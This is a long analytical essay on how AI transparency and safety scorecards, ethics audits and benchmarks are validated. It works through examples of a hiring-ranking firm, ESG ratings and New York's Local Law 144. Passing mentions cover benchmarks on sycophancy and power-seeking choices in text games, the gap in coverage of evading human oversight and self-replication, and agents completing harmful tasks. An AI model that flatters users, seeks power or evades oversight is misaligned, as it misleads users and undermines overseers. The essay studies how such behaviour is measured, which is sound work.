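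The order of Meta and Google DeepMind also depends on the scorecard. The institute rates Google DeepMind well above Meta, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta ahead, 21% to 20%. They read only the frameworks, and Meta's describes in more detail how a catastrophe might happen. Google DeepMind's leaves the company more discretion, with phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind's research and model documentation count in the institute's index but not in SaferAI's ratings.

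### Disclosing a practice, following it and preventing harm

A customer might take a high score to mean that the company discloses its practices, that it follows them, or that they reduce harm. The evidence is weaker for the second interpretation than for the first, and weakest for the third, as with a bug bounty.

Anyone can check whether a company has published its bounty rules, but scorers may disagree about how much detail is enough. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic full marks for its bounty, while Stanford, which wanted the key terms, gave it no point. Stanford's index counts disclosures, so it is good evidence of how much companies disclose.

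Checking whether the company follows the rules would require seeing the reports it received, the rewards it paid and the flaws it fixed. Published promises are weaker evidence because companies don't always keep them. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, where such results usually appear. Stelling and colleagues cite this case, but they score only the text of the framework, so a company can break a promise without losing points in their ratings. The Future of Life Institute does better by using news reports, but it too has to assume that official company reports are truthful.

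It is even harder to tell whether the bounty reduces harm. Attackers might exploit fewer flaws because outsiders reported them, or because the company hired better engineers. None of these scorecards tests the bounty's effect on harm. Stelling and colleagues suggest that better frameworks could make AI substantially safer, but only by assuming that higher-quality frameworks are associated with lower risk.

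The institute's domain on current harms comes closest to measuring outcomes. xAI got an F there partly because people reportedly used its Grok chatbot to create sexual images of children. Such evidence of harm deserves more weight than a missing policy document. However, the institute warns that its tests and incident reports probably understate real harm, and they can't show which company practices prevented harm.

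A low score may mean only that a company has not disclosed the relevant information, so a firm choosing a supplier could use the scorecards to find the gaps and ask each company about them before signing a contract.

### SB 53 and the next scorecards

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, legally requires some disclosures that were previously voluntary. It defines a large frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only their own staff use. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This rule is useful because Stelling and colleagues had found that companies sometimes weakened their frameworks without a clear justification.

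With each new frontier model, the developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may remove details to protect trade secrets or security. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow its own framework, which gives the company a reason to follow what it has published. But Stelling and colleagues point out that what legally counts as breaking a framework remains unclear.

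Scorecards have made little use of SB 53 so far. Stanford scored its latest edition before the law took effect. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, but Stelling and colleagues scored its older voluntary policy because that was more comprehensive.

The Future of Life Institute went further in July 2026 by showing its reviewers the parts of SB 53 relevant to each domain as background, while telling them to use their own judgement. The reviewers also criticised OpenAI for opposing the law, but this criticism concerns the company's lobbying rather than its compliance. A future scorecard could check whether the report on a company's next model contains evidence that the company kept each commitment in its framework.

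## Whether the indicators measure the principle

A developer can gain points on a scorecard by publishing more documents, and the ranking firm can improve its VCIO grade by writing a better datasheet. Those higher scores reflect greater transparency only if the scores measure transparency. Construct validity is the social science term for how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure.

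*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought into AI fairness research the idea that a quality nobody can observe directly has to be inferred from something observable, and that the inference may be wrong. Schools, for example, infer a teacher's effectiveness from evidence such as changes in pupils' test scores. The paper also discusses software that picked American patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need, but Black patients had less access to care and so cost less than white patients with the same needs. A model could therefore predict costs perfectly and still underestimate Black patients' needs. Only 18% of the patients whom one such model selected were Black.

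People also have to infer transparency. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree, so a transparency certificate needs evidence of how well its indicators measure transparency.

### Coverage, agreement and prediction

A measure should cover the whole concept it is meant to measure, a property Jacobs and Wallach call content validity. In 2023, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* stated that it captured the key dimensions of transparency for the models of the time, and expected its questions to change. The 2025 edition changed most of them, partly because companies could satisfy some of the old ones too easily.

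The index's latest edition has 12 indicators on how developers acquire data and nine on computing resources. These are more useful to a researcher or a copyright holder than to a rejected job applicant. The index scores developers, so it can't cover what an employer tells applicants. VDE's catalogue could have covered this but doesn't, while IEEE has a driver for it. When people understand a concept in conflicting ways, Jacobs and Wallach want whoever designs a measure of it to state which understanding they chose. The ranking firm's B would be easier to defend as a grade for "documentation for employers" than as one for transparency.

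A transparency score should also correlate with other measures of transparency (convergent validity) and correlate less with measures of other things (discriminant validity). The obvious check would be to assess the same product under both IEEE's and VDE's criteria, but nobody seems to have done this. Among the seven companies in both Stanford's transparency index and the Future of Life Institute's safety index, the two rankings correlate at 0.71, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is high for indices meant to measure different things. Open companies may also be safer, or companies may score higher on both indices if they publish a lot and answer questions.

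Seven companies are too few to settle whether the indicators measure the principle, because a correlation in so small a sample can disappear in a larger one. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests across seven AI models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

Whether a score predicts what happens in practice matters most to applicants. If a score measures transparency, people should be able to find out more about a high-scoring product than a low-scoring one, and have a better chance of contesting its mistakes. Disclosure doesn't guarantee either. Wan and colleagues found that developers usually publish the results of tests on their models, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped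 with the tests, so readers can't tell whether the answers were in a model's training data.

Experiments on explanations give more direct evidence, and much of it is discouraging. In 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Participants who could see how a simple model worked predicted its output better. But seeing a model's workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The same year, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether or not it was right.

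Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 with mazes, where a good explanation could save people from solving a hard maze themselves. A recruiter who reads "ranked low for lack of experience" can check the claim against the CV, but a list of 40 weighted factors might only look impressive. A firm rates higher under VCIO if it develops explanations with users' feedback, but users may like explanations that don't help them. A better indicator would be the share of planted ranking errors that recruiters catch with and without the explanation.

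### Reflections, parts and causes

Indicators can relate to transparency in three ways, and each needs different evidence.

| Relation to transparency | Example at the ranking firm | What an assessor needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Reflects it | Applicants know that software ranked them | Whether they learned this from the firm or employer, or from somewhere else |
| Forms part of it | Applicants receive a notice and an explanation | Whether the list leaves out an important part |
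| Helps cause it | A manager is responsible for disclosures | Whether firms with such a manager disclose more |

Indicators that reflect the same property should rise and fall together, as two thermometers in one room do, but indicators that measure different parts of a total need not. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health that need not correlate with each other. Similarly, a firm may give applicants excellent notice and terrible explanations. This doesn't make either indicator invalid, but leaving one out changes what the total measures.

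A cause can be present without its effect. An IEEE assessor who gives a firm a 5 for capable governance, a driver of transparency, has recorded a condition that experts expect to produce transparency but hasn't observed any transparency. The firm could have a capable manager, a clear organisation chart and a well-funded disclosure team, and still tell applicants nothing because its largest customer objects to disclosure.

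Some of IEEE's requirements are parts of transparency, such as telling people that a product contains AI. Others, such as good governance, are possible causes of it. When the two kinds are averaged, a firm whose good governance leads it to notify applicants that it uses AI gets credit twice for the same achievement, while a firm that doesn't notify them still gets credit for governance that has achieved nothing for applicants.

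Other schemes share this weakness. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company can score well in their ratings for setting a danger threshold, even if the threshold is too high to identify a dangerous model before release. In *Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI*, Skoric, Ghebreab and Sileno describe an earlier framework for judging a privacy assessment's method, process, report and outcome separately. Their own criteria for AI assessments cover norms, process, methodology, engagement and oversight, but have no separate heading for outcomes.

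### When a cause is worth auditing

AI audits can reasonably check for causes of harm before any harm occurs, just as building inspectors check sprinklers without waiting for a fire. Suppose a careful supplier has a 1% chance of leaking job applicants' data in a given year and a careless one has a 10% chance. If an employer thinks a supplier is equally likely to be either, a year without a leak should lower the employer's estimate of the chance that it is careless only from 50% to about 48%. The employer would learn much more by checking who has access to the data.

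The argument is stronger still for catastrophic risks. Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and similar industries learned gradually from accidents, but some harms from advanced AI could be irreversible, which would leave no chance to learn. An auditor therefore has to examine the safeguards beforehand. Some effects are also slow or hidden, such as an employee's decision years later about whether to report a problem.

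But an audit of causes works only if somebody has shown that the cause usually produces the effect. Engineers can set fire to a test room and see whether the sprinklers put it out. IEEE's experts have published no comparable test of their drivers. Relying on causes is also harder to justify for transparency, because its effects are common and appear quickly. An assessor can ask 200 applicants this week whether they knew about the software. Examining governance is a poor substitute for asking them, although it can help show why they didn't know and whether next year's applicants are likely to.

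### Whether two assessors would agree

A measure also has to be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when the thing it measures hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher with 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching probably hadn't changed that much.

For audits, the main worry is that the result depends on the assessor. No published study seems to have given two IEEE or VCIO assessors the same product, but several have tested similar judgements. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that scorers for Stanford's index initially agreed on about 85% of decisions in both 2023 and 2024. The figure was 89.4% in 2025, and 75.6% in Wang and colleagues' study of White House commitments.

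Chance inflates these agreement figures. The average score in the White House study was 53%, and two people who each awarded points at random on 53% of indicators would agree about half the time (0.53² + 0.47² ≈ 0.50). That study's scorers got only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. By the same rough calculation, Stanford's scorers got nearly four-fifths of the way in 2025.

More open-ended judgements give mixed results. For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), pairs of volunteers scored how AI developers and others report on social impacts, and gave the same score 85% of the time. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) had two assessors score security controls from 0 to 3. The assessors agreed exactly on 60% of the controls and came within one level on 96.7%. Huang and colleagues had verified mathematically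 that a stronger control can never make the result worse under their scoring rule, but the rule can't correct for assessors who enter different scores. Disagreement was concentrated where the evidence was narrative documents, which are also much of what IEEE asks for.

Experts can disagree for principled reasons. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental health experts rated AI responses, and only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the responses. They agreed least on boundaries and ethical disclaimers, where their clinical approaches led them to opposing judgments. An average of such ratings may not match any expert's view.

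Designers can improve agreement between assessors by asking narrower questions. Almost any two assessors will agree on whether the ranking firm has an ethics policy, but they will agree less often on whether the policy is any good, which matters more. A scheme that keeps only its most reliable indicators could therefore end up checking mainly whether documents exist.

### Aggregate confusion in ESG ratings

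Investors have faced this problem for longer with environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which score companies on a concept about as vague as responsible AI. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Agreement was lowest on governance, where the average correlation was 0.30. Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99, partly because creditworthiness is clearly defined as the probability of default.

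To find out why the agencies disagreed, Berg and colleagues sorted their 709 indicators into 64 categories and worked out how each agency combined them. They then split the disagreement into three sources:

| Source | Share | ESG example | Similar case among AI scorecards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement: different indicators for the same thing | 56% | Judging labour practices by staff turnover or by court cases | Anthropic's bug bounty, which got full marks in one study and no point in another |
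| Scope: different things included | 38% | Including lobbying or leaving it out | Including Google DeepMind's research or only its safety framework |
| Weight: different importance | 6% | Counting labour more than lobbying | Seven experts who each choose their own weights |

The exact split depends on how Berg and colleagues matched the indicators. If they had treated only identical indicators as comparable, all the disagreement would have counted as a difference in scope. But an alternative set of categories and data from another year both gave consistent results.

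The small share for weight suggests that designers of AI schemes should spend less time on weights and more on what each indicator accepts as evidence. How results are combined still matters, because the ESG agencies' rules were close to weighted averages, whereas a veto can lower a rating from A to G.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a company that did well with an agency in one category tended to do well with it in the others. An assessor's general impression of a company may be affecting its scores in individual categories. Anthropic has the best or joint-best grade in all six of the Future of Life Institute's domains. It may deserve those grades, but the institute could check for a rater effect by asking some reviewers to grade extracts from company policies with the names removed.

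Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) found from the relationship between ESG scores and stock returns that noisy ratings can still contain information, though this doesn't show that high-scoring companies treat people better. They also argue against standardising the ratings, because that would fix an imperfect measure in place and companies could learn to manipulate it. Similarly, if everyone assessing AI used the same checklist, they might agree with each other even when the checklist led them to the wrong conclusion.

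### What AI benchmarks measure

Researchers have tested the validity of AI benchmarks (standard tests for models) much more than that of ethics audits. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half used a contested definition of their subject or none at all, and nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured that subject, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). The review covered leading academic conferences, so it may have missed benchmarks that companies published themselves.

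Benchmark coverage is also uneven. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that matched about 195,000 benchmark questions to the model capabilities and tendencies that matter under the EU's AI Act. About 62% of the relevant coverage concerned hallucination, where a model makes things up, and none concerned evading human oversight or self-replication.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They combined 12 ordinary benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, into one capability score for each chat model. They then correlated the models' rankings on this score with their rankings on each safety benchmark. A negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on that safety benchmark.

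| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving responses that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

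The average correlation between the ordinary benchmarks was about 68%, so the top three look much like further tests of capability. A company could train a larger model, score higher on those three and advertise the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing".

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. But given that correlation, a company claiming progress on safety should show more improvement than capability alone would predict. Ren and colleagues note that a low correlation doesn't prove a benchmark is good. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 could count as less safe than GPT-2 because it's capable enough to help design weapons.

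In a later study of how safety benchmarks relate to each other, Meera Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. In a subset of the benchmarks, a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias test, was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John go to the gym, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, but a model could choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

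The weak agreement between safety benchmarks doesn't prove that the benchmarks are bad. Desai and colleagues accept that safety may have several distinct parts, as the Apgar score does. If it does, a buyer can't treat one benchmark's result as a measure of safety in general.

Wang, Han and colleagues show how misleading a single score can be. In R-Judge, one of the tests they examined, a model decides whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. The main score (F1) combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all the unsafe records and is right 52.7% of the time. It scores 2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

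In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B ranked as the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. But it labelled only 4% of the harmless records on R-Judge as safe. AgentHarm's score doesn't distinguish an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails, so a model that is bad at the tasks can look safe. The benchmarks still provide some information, since AgentHarm's results had a correlation of 0.72 with a separate test of compliance with harmful requests, after an adjustment for the models' general knowledge.

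Ethics audit scores may reflect a firm's capacity for paperwork, much as safety benchmark scores can reflect a model's general capability, a problem known as safetywashing. A large firm with a good compliance department could score well on transparency, fairness and accountability without doing much about any of them. Researchers could test this by checking whether audit scores correlate more strongly with the size of the compliance department than with what applicants know.

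### How many certificate holders are unsafe?

Even an audit that measures something real can certify many unsafe firms. In an invented example, 100 firms apply and 30 are unsafe. The audit passes 90% of the safe firms and 50% of the unsafe ones. Later, unsafe applicants learn what auditors look for and 80% of them pass, though they are no safer.

| | At first | After unsafe firms learn |
|---|---|---|
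| Safe firms that pass | 63 | 63 |
| Unsafe firms that pass | 15 | 24 |
| All certificate holders | 78 | 87 |
| Share of holders that are unsafe | 19% | 28% |

At first, the certificate is moderately useful, because choosing a certified firm reduces an employer's risk of getting an unsafe one from 30% to 19%. Once unsafe firms learn to pass more often, the risk is 28%, and the certificate is almost useless to the employer. If unsafe firms passed 90% of the time, as safe ones do, choosing a certified firm would not reduce the risk at all.

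This could look like success in the scheme's own statistics, because the pass rate has risen from 78% to 87%. The same rise would occur if the audit stayed as strict as before and the share of unsafe applicants fell from 30% to 7.5%, in which case only about 4% of certificate holders would be unsafe. The pass rate would be the same under either explanation, so telling them apart requires checking the firms by a method that doesn't depend on the audit.

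### The data a validation study would need

To find out how often an audit passes unsafe firms, researchers would need records of every applicant, including those that failed or withdrew. A public registry of certificate holders isn't enough. They would also need the score and evidence for each indicator, because a total score can be useful even if one of its indicators is useless. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues similarly for publishing results for individual benchmark questions.

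Data on outcomes must come from outside the audit. For the ranking firm, researchers could ask applicants what they knew, submit pairs of applications that differ only in age, and count how many challenges succeed. The people collecting these results shouldn't know which products have certificates. A second assessor should independently score a sample of the products to show how much the grades depend on the assessor.

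Careful firms are probably more likely to apply for certification, so certified products could do better even if certification changes nothing. Researchers should measure outcomes before and after the audit, and compare them with outcomes for similar products that weren't audited. If a scheme has more applicants than it can assess at once, it could choose at random which firms go first and use those still waiting as the comparison. The study would also have to record each change to the software.

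The number of products a study needs depends heavily on the outcome it measures. If 8% of uncertified products and 5% of certified ones had a serious incident each year, it would need about 1,050 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 40% of uncertified products and 70% of certified ones passed a simple test of whether applicants knew about the software, about 40 in each group would be enough.

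## How organisations respond when indicators carry rewards

A certificate can win customers for the ranking firm and a bad audit can lose them, so the firm has a reason to raise its score as cheaply as it can. In the earlier calculation about pass rates, a certificate became almost useless once unsafe firms learned to pass. Firms can learn to pass without lying, and often without anyone intending to deceive.

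### Box-ticking, poor indicators and fraud

Box-ticking means meeting a requirement in form when the condition it is meant to secure is absent. People also use the word for any dull paperwork, so it is easily confused with two other problems. Suppose a scheme requires a person at the ranking firm to review every challenge to a ranking. An assessor who looked only at the log of reviews would give full marks to all three firms below.

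| Problem | What happens | Is the log true? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Staff log reviews that nobody carried out | No | Penalties |
| Box-ticking | A reviewer opens each challenge and clicks "confirmed" after ten seconds | Yes | Checking the reviews themselves |
| Honest compliance with a poor indicator | A trained reviewer studies each challenge for an hour, but the employer has already filled the job | Yes | A better requirement |

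Box-ticking doesn't require a bad motive. A reviewer with 300 challenges to clear by Friday may click through them because there is no time for anything else. The categories can also overlap. A firm that reviews carefully but too late to matter starts box-ticking if it realises this and keeps advertising the reviews.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, firms whose boards regularly discuss ethics may well be more careful than other firms when nobody rewards those discussions. If minutes of the discussions earn points in an audit, careless boards will start to produce them too.

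Goodhart's law describes the tendency of indicators to become less informative once they are rewarded, but not how quickly this happens. Meeting minutes are easy to produce, so they should lose their value as an indicator quickly. The share of applicants who know that software ranked them should stay informative for longer, because the easiest way for a firm to raise it is to tell them. Indicators can fail in several distinct ways, which need different remedies.

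### Effort moves to what the auditor measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Rewarding a measured task encourages more work on it but also discourages work on the rest, because the worker gives up some of the reward for every hour spent on other tasks.

A compliance officer at the ranking firm, for example, works 40 hours a week on two tasks and finds them equally pleasant. One is writing explanations and other documents, for which an auditor awards a point an hour. The other is checking that employers forward the explanations to applicants, which nobody measures. Applicants need both, so suppose that their benefit is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other:

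| Pay | Hours on documents | Hours on checking | Audit score | Benefit to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary, with instructions to split the time equally | 20 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Bonus for each audit point | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| The same bonus, but the officer also cares about applicants | 30 | 10 | 30 | 300 |

The bonus raises the score and lowers the benefit in both cases. This helps explain why an employer may prefer to pay a fixed wage even when it can measure output well, which was one of the puzzles Holmstrom and Milgrom tried to solve. The firm could also measure the checking, or assign it to a second employee whose pay doesn't depend on the audit.

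The example assumes that the tasks compete for time, but they don't always. An officer who writes an explanation for applicants may notice that nobody has arranged to send it. Rewarding documents would then improve the unmeasured work too.

### Policies separate from daily work

Organisations can also tick boxes when no bonus depends on it. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them to. Conforming brings them legitimacy and resources, and improves their chances of survival. When the expected structure doesn't suit the work, organisations loosen the connection between the two, which sociologists call decoupling.

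Suppose the ranking firm promises its customers that an ethics committee will approve every significant change to its model. The committee meets four times a year and the engineers update the model every week, so the engineers learn to label most updates "maintenance". The committee's minutes are accurate and the engineers are doing what their managers want, so nobody has much reason to ask what "maintenance" includes.

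In a 2016 study, Sonia Kang and colleagues sent American employers 1,600 invented applications, some of which gave clues that the applicant was Black or Asian. Employers whose advertisements said they valued diversity were no less likely to discriminate against these applicants than other employers. An auditor could not have identified the employers who discriminated less by counting diversity statements.

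Organisations also tend to grow more alike as they conform to the same expectations, a process Boxenbaum discusses in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*. The first recruitment firm with an AI ethics policy may be unusually conscientious, but once every firm has one, the policy no longer helps an employer choose between them.

### Auditors check what they can check

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting professor Michael Power, describes how auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Auditors there often couldn't judge the work itself, so they examined the organisation's own systems for controlling it, and organisations rearranged themselves to be easy to audit.

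At the ranking firm, an auditor can't tell whether 100,000 applicants were ranked in the right order. The auditor can confirm that the firm has a quality procedure, that a manager signs it each month, and that somebody files the signatures. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit consists largely of such checks. This approach is reasonable because controls matter and no auditor could inspect everything, but it fails when nobody tests whether the controls catch errors. To test this, the auditor could plant 20 obvious errors in the rankings and count how many the procedure catches.

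Power's book is an argument based mainly on British experience, and it doesn't measure how often audits become rituals. New York City has since provided much better data on AI, and an example of what happens when organisations decide for themselves whether they need an audit.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York's City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023. No jurisdiction had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and given candidates certain notices. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

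The auditor must be independent and calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

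American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, but it would be publishing evidence for anyone who wanted to sue.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under DCWP's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their decisions. The employer decides whether its use of a tool is covered, and an applicant has no formal way to challenge that decision.

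For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues asked 155 students to act as job seekers and search 391 employers' websites, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found bias audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had published both documents in a form that seemed to meet the law.

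An employer with no audit might not use such tools, might use them in a way the law doesn't cover, or might email its notices to applicants, so we can't conclude from the data that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify those that don't. They asked employers to correct the record, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. Another company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

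Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios fell below 0.8. This was surprisingly few, because auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 and didn't reply when Wright and colleagues asked about it. This is what one would expect to see if employers hid bad results, but it doesn't prove that they did, and the tools may simply have been fair.

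Employers had good financial reasons to stay silent. A fine of $1,500 a day is at most $547,500 a year for a single violation, while a discrimination case can cost much more. A lawyer could reasonably advise a client with a bad audit that breaking the city's law would risk less money than disclosing the audit.

Some employers complied in ways that helped applicants very little. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without success. Most audits were tables of ratios with hardly any explanation. One employer posted its audit under a long disclaimer, in which it argued that the law didn't cover its software. It may have been unusually cautious, since it published an audit it thought it could withhold. But an applicant would have struggled to understand the document.

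### A good ratio and a bad shortlist

An employer that does hire an auditor can still influence the result. Cen and Alur point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city lets the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can leave out data from certain periods if it discloses the omission.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024. They ended up with 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. One of their criticisms is that the required statistics often don't reflect how employers use the tools. The ranking firm shows why this matters. Suppose 150 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the recruiter reads only the top thirty applications:

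| Measure | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored above the median | 78 of 150 | 72 of 150 | 0.92 |
| Reached the top thirty | 21 of 150 | 9 of 150 | 0.43 |

The auditor could correctly report a ratio of 0.92, well above the four-fifths threshold, even though women are less than half as likely as men to have their applications read. An employer that publishes this figure in good faith is complying honestly with a poor indicator, but one that knows about the shortlist and still advertises its software as free of bias is complying only in form.

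Missing data can have a similar effect, because many applicants don't state their sex or race. Suppose the software selects 250 of 500 men and 210 of 500 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.84. It also selects 90 of 300 people who didn't state their sex. If 200 of those 300 were women and the software selected only 30 of them, the true ratio would be about 0.66. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data of this kind could often have hidden a violation of the four-fifths rule.

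Employers that use the same vendor's tool may pool their data for an audit, provided that each contributes some of its own. A supermarket chain's bad results could then be masked by good ones from law firms. Audits are also hard to compare from year to year, because some employers and auditors overwrote each old audit by posting the new one at the same web address.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

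In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that found DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached DCWP. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one test caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

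DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. DCWP had an "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews but did not use it, and did not consult the city's technology office, though it could have. The regulator's own practice therefore differed from its written procedure, which is a form of decoupling.

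All 32 of those companies had posted an audit, so even a perfect review of them would have missed the main problem, which was the employers that had posted nothing and were most likely to be ignoring the law.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But most test complaints had failed to reach it, so it would have received few complaints even if non-compliance had been widespread. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised better handling of complaints, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had reported. The Comptroller thinks the law allows this proactive work, but Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives DCWP no such power.

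The city has taken a harder line in 2026. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became DCWP's commissioner, and the department has more money and staff and a new research division, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm lists algorithmic decisions among DCWP's priorities, alongside pricing and subscriptions. *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, published in The Chief in October, reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. More staff would help with poor reviews and lost complaints, but employers still decide first whether the law covers them.

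### What the ranking firm should do in New York

Local Law 144 places its duties on employers, so the firm that supplies the ranking software has none. The firm still has influence, because its customers will ask it whether they need an audit. It could suggest that they describe the ranking as one factor among many. But the recruiter never reads the application of someone ranked 31st, so the ranking is the only factor for that applicant. An employer that uses the software this way seems to be relying on its output alone.

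The firm should therefore tell customers that the law probably applies. It should also give the auditor more than the law requires: the impact ratio for the shortlist, separate results for each type of employer, the number of applicants with missing data, and a test for age bias. A competitor that offers only the required ratio may look better, and some employers will prefer that competitor. The city could remove this disadvantage by requiring these figures from everyone.

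### Compliance documents written by AI

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a tool from their audit company, Eticas, that automates the tests in Local Law 144. An impact ratio is simple arithmetic, so a program should save time and make fewer mistakes than a person with a spreadsheet. But the program will also calculate a ratio from incomplete data, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino list data reliability among the problems they met.

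Language models can also draft policies, risk registers and whole assurance cases. This must save a lot of drafting time, but there is little independent evidence of how much of that saving remains after someone has checked the draft properly. In 2025, Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman of NASA examined proposals to use language models to write or assess assurance arguments and called for better evidence before anyone relied on them.

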